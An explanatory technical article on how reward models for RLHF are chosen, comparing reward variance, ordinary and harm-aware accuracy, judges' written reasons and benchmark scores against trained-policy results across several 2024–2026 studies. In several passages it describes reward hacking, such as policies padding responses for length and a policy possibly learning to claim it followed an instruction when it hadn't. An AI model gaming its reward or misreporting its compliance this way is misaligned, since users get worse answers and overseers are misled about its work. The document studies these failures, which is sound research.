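To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five new reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labelled, varying how many were on-policy, meaning that the starting policy had generated them. The other pairs were off-policy and came from UltraFeedback.

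The sixth reward model was artificial. It used ArmoRM's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking and removed most of the variance on those prompts. The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before measuring variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
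| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They trained a policy three times with each reward model, each time for the equivalent of three passes over the prompts. The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one imperfect reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a lower variance than all five trained reward models.

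The next table shows how well each property predicted the gain in true reward early in training, after half a pass over the prompts. It includes a repeat of the experiment with a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The figures are Pearson correlations. The combined measure averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of pair.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain, Pythia-2.8B | Correlation with gain, Pythia-1B |
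|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.409 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.283 | 0.290 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.507 | −0.070 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.940 | 0.892 |

Variance predicted the rise in the reward model's own score even better, with a correlation of 0.982 for the larger policy and 0.941 for the smaller one. This makes sense because variance determines how fast the policy raises that score, while the usefulness of the increase depends on the reward model's accuracy.

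The correlations with the true reward are much less certain than they look, because they appear to rest on only six reward models. With six points, a measured correlation of 0.834 is compatible with a real correlation anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.98, and one of −0.507 is compatible with no correlation. The fall from 0.834 to 0.409 in the repeat is therefore unsurprising.

The sixth reward model also does most of the work. Among the five trained ones, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999. On those five alone, nobody could tell whether a policy learned faster because its reward model spread the scores more widely or because it ranked the policy's own responses better. Only the artificial model separates the two explanations, and no developer would build a reward model like it. On half of the prompts it gives practically no signal, so it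 resembles the true reward with half of the training prompts thrown away. (Other fractions and other divisors gave similar trends.)

Of the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses and the lowest variance. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback's responses would have chosen this model. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher score without getting better.

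The advantage of a less accurate reward model was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall, as it does in over-optimisation. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer who can train for a long time has more reason to prefer accuracy than one who stops early, though many RLHF runs make only a few passes over the prompts.

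Multiplying the scores by ten increases their variance and makes the gradient larger, but when the gradient comes from a handful of samples, its noise grows by the same factor. In preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change the trends. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between better and worse responses, or combining several reward models so that they are less likely all to give nearly equal scores to the responses to a prompt. They leave open how best to do this.

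### The same reward model with a different policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and what the policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to a careful proof and another only to a clear diagram, and both are equally good answers. A policy that sometimes writes proofs but never draws diagrams will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn almost nothing from the second, which gives all its answers the same low score. A policy that draws diagrams but never writes proofs will learn faster from the second. Razin and colleagues prove a result of this form for policies that start with equal true reward.

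They also trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models. Which reward model worked best depended on the starting policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it didn't produce the highest true reward because it was inaccurate.

### How a mediocre reply can trap training

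Variance at the start of training is only part of the explanation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which several of the same researchers published in April 2026, tracks which responses gain probability during training. It shows that a correct score can slow a policy's learning and a wrong one can speed it up.

Here is a policy with three possible replies. The true rewards come from the paper's demonstration, and the probabilities are invented. The last column shows what happens if the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre reply −1.

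| Reply | Starting probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push with mediocre reply scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1.0 | +0.009 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.8 | +0.420 | −0.012 |
| Bad | 39% | −1.0 | −0.429 | −0.008 |

With the true rewards, the average score is 0.10, so both the excellent and the mediocre reply score above average. But the rate at which a reply's logit rises is also proportional to the reply's probability, and the mediocre reply is 60 times as common, so its logit rises 47 times as fast. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, the excellent reply loses probability even though it has the highest score.

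If training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty, the probability of the excellent reply falls from 1% to about 0.03%, while that of the mediocre one rises above 99.9%. The policy is then nearly stuck, because almost every response earns 0.8 and so the reward variance and the gradient are close to zero. It eventually escapes, but reaching a 50% probability of the excellent reply takes more than 400 times as long as it would if the mediocre reply were scored wrongly. Training that relied on samples would do worse, because the excellent reply would turn up only about once in 3,000 tries.

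The reward model with the wrong score orders only two of the three pairs correctly, because it doesn't distinguish the mediocre reply from the bad one. Its starting variance is also much lower, 0.04 against 0.77 for the true rewards. Choosing by either accuracy or starting variance would therefore select the true rewards and lead the policy into the trap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that its slow case comes from variance collapsing during training, not from low variance at the start.

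Whether the error helps depends on how long training lasts. With the true rewards, the policy quickly reaches an average true reward of nearly 0.8 and then stalls. With the wrong score, it improves very little for most of the time it needs to learn to give the excellent reply, then improves suddenly and overtakes the policy trained on the true rewards. A developer who stopped before that point would get a far better policy from the true rewards. In the Pythia experiment the opposite happened: the less accurate reward models were ahead early, and the risk of decline came later. Neither result supports a general rule that less accurate reward models suit short training.

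The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent reply is rare enough at the start. But making that reply a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between the two training times only about threefold. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and replies that share no features, so learning one reply doesn't affect another.

That last assumption is doubtful for language models. A half-correct proof and a correct one share many steps, so learning to write the first may make a policy more likely to write the second. The paper shows that when the best and the mediocre response are similar in this sense, the trap does not necessarily slow training. If they are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre response may even be necessary to reach the best one. If learning one response makes the other less likely, the trap gets worse.

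An experiment with a real language model shows both possibilities. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added formatting rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule the response followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one rule was noticeably easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that rule from the half-point reward. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of rules, the policy learned both from the half-point reward even though one had started out much easier. A program can check these rules, so the experiment didn't use a reward model, but a reward model that gives decent scores to half-right responses could have the same effect.

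### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on training:

- It is harmful to score a bad response above the best one, because the policy may learn to give the bad response. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm if that response is common, since the policy may get stuck on it.
- A wrong score is usually benign if it is below the policy's average, because training pushes the response down anyway. The exception is a response that was in fact the best. Errors on very improbable responses are benign too.
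- It can be beneficial to give a mediocre response a low score when it is much more common than the best response.

A reward error on an improbable response can be harmless in a short training run but ruinous if training continues for long enough. The paper proves that such an error has little effect up to a given time if the response's initial probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as that time increases. The claim about improbable responses is therefore consistent with over-optimisation, where a rare response with a very high score can take over the policy.

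### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. The paper proposes harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as an error only if the rejected response scores at least as high as both the preferred response and the policy's average score on that prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. If the policy averages 0.5, training will make both responses less likely, so the mistake isn't counted. If the policy averages 0.25, training will make the rejected response more likely, so the mistake counts. The researchers estimated the average by sampling ten responses per prompt from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training it.

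Harm-aware accuracy is always at least as high as ordinary accuracy on the same pairs. A reward model could even get 100% without being able to rank any of the test responses, if it overrated everything the policy wrote and scored all the test responses lower.

The researchers trained four starting policies with each of 13 public reward models, running each combination three times and again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the other measure did, but its correlation with the gain was never much above 0.4 in the main comparison and was sometimes negative. The table gives results for three of the policies, calculated from the paper's rounded averages. The correlations compare rankings (Spearman), and the last three columns give gains in true reward.

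| Starting policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Gain with top model by ordinary accuracy | Gain with top model by harm-aware accuracy | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 |

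Selecting by harm-aware accuracy identified the best of the 13 reward models for both Llama policies, while selecting by ordinary accuracy did not. For OLMo, selecting by harm-aware accuracy led to a slightly worse choice than selecting by ordinary accuracy. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six, so the improvement is promising but not established.

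The researchers also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was more likely to write, as their theory of benign errors suggests. This didn't help consistently.

The effect of internlm2-1_8b-reward, one of the 13 reward models, depended heavily on the starting policy. It gave the best result for OLMo, a gain of 0.281, and by far the worst for the smaller Llama, whose true reward fell by 1.945. Its ordinary accuracy was 0.828 in both cases because the test pairs were the same. Its harm-aware accuracy was 0.854 for OLMo and 0.850 for the Llama, so the new measure didn't predict the fall either. Slow learning can't explain a fall this large. The Llama must have learned from the reward model to produce responses that ArmoRM scored very badly.

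### Does variance explain the accuracy paradox?

Chen and colleagues compared their best-performing reward model with their most accurate one, looking at the rewards each gave during training and how far each moved the policy. If variance explains the paradox, the best-performing reward model should have given more variable rewards and moved the policy further.

| Task | Rewards from the best-performing model, compared with the most accurate | Average KL divergence of its policy | Fits the variance explanation? |
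|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Higher and more variable | Lower | Partly |
| Factuality | Higher and less variable | Higher | No |
| Completeness | Lower and more variable | Higher | Yes |

Only the completeness result fits the explanation on both counts. The paper's results describe the best-performing model's factuality rewards as less variable, which contradicts the explanation, but its analysis a few paragraphs later calls them more varied. The average reward doesn't matter, because a constant added to every score cancels out.

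Even the matches are weak evidence, because the comparison describes rewards over the course of training, whereas the theorem concerns the spread of scores among the starting policy's responses to a single prompt. Rewards vary more when they rise a lot during training, so the variability could be a result of the policy learning well rather than the cause.

A more accurate relevance model may plausibly have produced rewards with less variance. The published settings give +0.3 for relevant text and −0.3 for irrelevant text, so if a reward model accepts a share q of the policy's sentences as relevant, the variance per sentence is 0.36 · q · (1 − q). Suppose 90% of the sentences are relevant and an accurate reward model accepts 90%, for a variance of 0.032. A harsher and less accurate reward model that accepts only 60% has a variance of 0.086, nearly three times as much. But the additional variance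 comes from mistakes, so it would speed up learning without necessarily making the answers more relevant.

Training a reward model for longer could just as well have had the opposite effect. After two training steps, a classifier has learned almost nothing and probably gives nearly every sentence the same label, so reward variance is close to zero. Variance should then increase as the classifier learns to tell sentences apart. The variance explanation therefore works only if variance peaked at moderate accuracy and then fell.

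Differences in reward scale may also have affected the completeness results. The settings give a single mean and standard deviation for rescaling the completeness scores. If the researchers used them for every reward model, the models with more widely spread scores also had a larger reward scale, which has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. The reward models would then have differed in how strongly they trained the policy as well as in accuracy.

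Measuring how much each reward model's scores vary across the starting policy's answers to each prompt would show whether the moderately accurate models had the highest variance. Repeating the training with several random seeds and a common reward scale would show whether the more accurate reward models do train worse language models.

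## Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of response pairs with known preferences. But reward models with almost identical scores can train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) showed this with two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better of two responses.

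Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B is a larger model that another team trained specifically to judge responses. On HelpSteer3, which contains experts' preferences, Qwen3-14B had a pairwise accuracy of 74.1% and RRM-32B had 74.7%. Their respective accuracies were 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The judge compared each policy response with a reference response from another model, and the policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 if not. Responses more than 40–60% longer than the reference (the threshold depended on the reference's length) automatically received −1, which limited what the policy could gain by padding.

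The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of conversation, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. The average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judges' written reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a bad presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to include a bulleted list, and the other is cold. A judge may correctly choose the first response but give the reason that bullets are easy to scan. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts can then learn to add bullets instead of showing sympathy.

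One test of how often this happens used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the known preference or the annotators' comments, and then to check whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive points. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts, the explanation failed this check 59.0% of the time on HelpSteer3, 36.7% on RewardBench 2 and 62.4% on PPE. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%.

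They also trained new judges from Qwen3 models in two ways. The first rewarded a judge for every correct verdict, and the second only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. The table shows how the policies performed with each judge. The policy's score is an average over eight tests, and it was 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
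|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 82.7% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 89.8% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 87.9% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 88.1% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 92.0% | 29.2% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 59.0% | not reported |

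Training the smaller judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it scored half a point lower. That policy also scored lower on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, at 58.3 instead of 64.8. With the larger judge, accuracy and the policy's score both rose slightly.

Lai and colleagues report that the reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly with the policies' scores, at 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE. The share of pairs for which a reward model gave both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated with those scores at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

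Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, accuracy correlates with the policy's score at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65, and the stricter measure at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. Accuracy therefore predicted the policy's score fairly well among judges built from the same family of models, but it did not predict the poor result with RRM-32B, which came from another team. Most of the reported correlations are consistent with an average score of about 54.8 for the policy trained with RRM-32B. That would be the lowest of the seven but still slightly above the starting policy, so the collapse may have been a fall from an earlier peak.

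The measure of reasons has weaknesses too. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged what matched them. People checked only 53 of its decisions, though they mostly agreed with them. A judge's written reasons may also justify a verdict it reached in some other way. The measure can therefore indicate a problem, but it can't prove what caused a policy to fail.

### Matching people's reasons

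In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points and had a language model match these one-to-one with the judge's points. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that its own points matched.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both judges chose the correct response. o3 noted that the other response exceeded the limit and omitted the product's name. Its rationale included three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini's included none. o3-mini praised the emojis and the heading, which labeled the advertisements as under 100 characters. A policy trained with such a judge could learn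 to claim that it had followed an instruction when it hadn't.

Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, one on verdicts alone and one on verdicts and reasons. The two earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts during training. But training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both raised it to 0.37. In the verdict-only judge, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

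The policy trained with the judge that gave better reasons scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended responses, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the other judge. On the test's difficult general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

In this case, choosing by a harder benchmark would have led to the right judge. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences and resistance to being swayed by style, the judge trained on reasons scored 87.1% and the other judge 84.9%. On JudgeBench, which requires more reasoning, they scored 82.0% and 75.7%. RM-Bench scores might also have been a reason to doubt RRM-32B, which scored 73.1%, while another specialised judge of the same size scored 83.9%.

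### Larger reward models and response length

Reward models that output a single score can also differ less on a benchmark than they do when used for training. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5. They tested them on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that covers conversation, safety and reasoning, and used them to train a seven-billion-parameter policy.

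| Size of reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 91.98% |
| 14 billion | 93.22% |
| 32 billion | 93.56% |
| 72 billion | 95.15% |

The policy trained with the largest reward model had the highest style-corrected score on ArenaHard, an earlier version of the test above. It also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025 than the policy trained with the smallest reward model. Programming scores differed by less than 1%.

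With the smallest reward model, the policy earned more reward by writing longer responses, and its ArenaHard score was considerably higher without the style correction than with it. Response lengths were much more stable with the largest reward model. The researchers had noticed that smaller reward models' scores depended more on style, and training evidently amplified this.

They found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but the highest-scoring reward model didn't always train the best one. They suggest that once scores pass 90%, small gains matter less than whether a policy can exploit the reward model. Chance differences between training runs also make the comparison less reliable.

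Training settings also mattered. With the 7B reward model, averaging the loss differently and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps and improved the ArenaHard score. Training with the 72B reward model needed neither change, nor a KL penalty, and a benchmark score can't reflect this difference.

### Benchmarks designed to predict training

Some newer benchmarks include evidence of how well they predict a trained policy's performance. PPE (2024) compares measures of reward models with the results of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without scoring its new responses as it learns. Lai and colleagues object that DPO uses a fixed dataset. The policy therefore has less opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes than it would with PPO.

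RewardBench 2 (2025) uses new prompts and harder comparisons, with one good response and three worse ones for most prompts. According to Lai and colleagues, its creators found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results but often failed to predict the policy after reinforcement learning. (Lai and colleagues split each set of four responses into three pairs, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable with scores that require a reward model to pick the best of four.)

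*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this link for answers tailored to individual users. Each of the benchmark's 2,830 questions comes with a list of what the user wants covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the list and one that avoids it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality but scored the ones that avoid the list somewhat lower, so the pairs differ in quality as well as in how well they suit the user.

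The reward models normally received no information about the user. Adding the user's past questions generally made them less accurate, because they had never learned to use such data. Turning those questions into a list of the user's likely preferences avoided most of this drop in accuracy and often improved it.

For the comparison with trained policies, Ma and colleagues used six reward models and a policy with half a billion parameters. They tried best-of-16 and PPO without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged the answers against each user's list. The table averages their results over three subject areas. The policy scored 0.136 before optimisation.

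| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| internlm2-20b | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the Spearman correlation between reward-model accuracy and the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, it was 0.14 or less. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but with six reward models, a correlation of at least 0.37 in either direction would arise by chance about half the time. They measured each reward model's accuracy to within about three points, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few models.

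The reward model that scored highest on the benchmark did train the best policy with both methods. The large exception to the benchmark's ranking was internlm2-1.8b, which was the least accurate of the six but trained the second-best policy. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. In the work on harm-aware accuracy, the same reward model trained one small policy very well and another very badly, so its effect seems unusually hard to predict from accuracy.

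### When accuracy did predict the policy

*Elephant in the Room* provides the clearest evidence that more accurate reward models train better policies. It used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, with four reward models of about seven billion parameters each. The paper measured the reward models' accuracy on a public preference dataset whose labels GPT-4 had corrected. Three annotators compared each trained policy's responses with the dataset's preferred responses.

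| Reward model | Accuracy on the cleaned dataset | RewardBench average | Policy's wins | Policy's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 59.2% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 66.0% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 64.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 74.7% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models led to fewer losses in every case. GPT-4 ranked the four policies in the same order. Accuracy on the cleaned dataset predicted the results better than RewardBench, which placed Ziya above Pythia. A larger Starling model, used as an automatic judge, gave similar results, but it may have favored the same responses as the smaller one, a problem the human comparisons don't have.

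The policy trained with Beaver earned the highest reward during training but turned out worst, while the one trained with Starling earned the lowest and turned out best. Reward models use different scales, so their raw scores can't be used to compare policies trained with different reward models.

*Elephant in the Room* found the same advantage with PRO, a supervised method that learns from a reward model's scores. A Starling reward model with 80.2% accuracy led to better policies than a small Pythia model with 59.4%. More accurate reward models also generally trained better policies in the *Nemotron-Cascade* results and among the judges trained on reasons.

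### Why the results differ

A large part of the disagreement comes from how much the reward models differ in accuracy. In *Elephant in the Room*, accuracy ranges over 32 points, from worse than guessing to fairly good. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, it ranges over only 3.4 points on HelpSteer3. If r is the correlation over a wide range, and the reward models in a second study vary k times as much in accuracy, the correlation there should be

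kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²),

provided that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter around it. A correlation of 0.8 over the wide range would fall to 0.13 if accuracy varied a tenth as much. Accuracy can thus be useful for rejecting bad reward models and nearly useless for choosing among good ones.

A narrow range of accuracy matters less if the reward models are otherwise alike. Lai and colleagues' six Qwen3 judges were close in accuracy, yet accuracy still predicted fairly well how the policies performed. The judges came from one model family and differed mainly in size and training. RRM-32B differed in other ways, which accuracy didn't measure. Wen and colleagues' reward models, which differed only in label noise, fit the same pattern.

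The source of the test responses also matters. *Elephant in the Room* used the same dataset to measure accuracy and to evaluate the policies. Ma and colleagues' test pairs came from Gemini, which writes far better than a policy with half a billion parameters, so a reward model could misjudge those pairs and still rank the policy's own answers well. That might explain the success of internlm2-1.8b. Prompts matter as well. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made the policy's training unstable or caused it to collapse. The researchers therefore trained the policy on prompts from the reward model's dataset and left out mathematics and competitive programming.

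A flawed reward model also does less damage in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning, because best-of-n stays closer to the starting policy. For best-of-16, the KL divergence from that policy is at most about 1.8. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, every reward model improved the policy's score with best-of-16, and scores ranged from 0.179 to 0.226. After PPO, they ranged from 0.077 to 0.333, and two of the six policies were worse than before training. A benchmark can therefore predict best-of-n results well and still fail to identify a reward model that makes the policy worse in reinforcement learning.

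### Checks before adopting a reward model

The cheapest check is to sample several of the policy's own responses to each planned training prompt, have people compare them, and count how often the reward model ranks them the same way. For a pointwise reward model, a grouped AUC serves the same purpose. If the reward model is generative, the developer should also read the reasons it generates, since RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed most in their reasons.

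A test with about 800 comparisons measures an accuracy near 75% to within three points. That is enough to reject a reward model that does little better than guessing, but distinguishing 74.1% from 74.7% would take tens of thousands. Wen and colleagues found that testing on the policy's own responses only slightly improved the prediction for PPO, so a good result is only a reason to continue testing.

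Next, the developer can use the reward model to choose the best of 16 or more responses to each prompt, and have an independent judge compare these with randomly chosen responses to the same prompts. The judge shouldn't belong to the same model family as the reward model or have been trained on the same preference data. Repeating the comparison with more responses per prompt shows whether quality starts to fall, and measuring the chosen responses' length and formatting shows which lengths and formats the reward model favours.

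This takes more computing than the first check but no training, and it may predict the result of training much better than a benchmark does. In Ma and colleagues' data, ranking the six reward models by their best-of-16 results gives almost the same order as ranking them by their PPO results, with a correlation of 0.94. The same language model judged both, which may have raised the correlation. However, the test did not show that PPO could make the policy worse. The policy's score rose from 0.136 to 0.179 when internlm2-20b chose the best of 16 responses, but fell from 0.136 to 0.077 after PPO training with the same reward model.

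To find out how a reward model will affect the trained model, a developer needs to do a short training run with the same algorithm and settings as the planned one. The developer should save the policy at several points and have an independent judge compare each version with the starting policy. The tests should include skills that the reward model doesn't measure, such as mathematics, and correct for length and style. If two reward models produce similar policies, the developer should repeat the runs with other random seeds.

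A short trial run can still end before training collapses. With Nvidia's 7B reward model, training stayed stable for 350 steps under one group of settings and 950 under another, so a 200-step trial would have ended before either collapse. The developer therefore needs to keep testing the policy throughout the full run.
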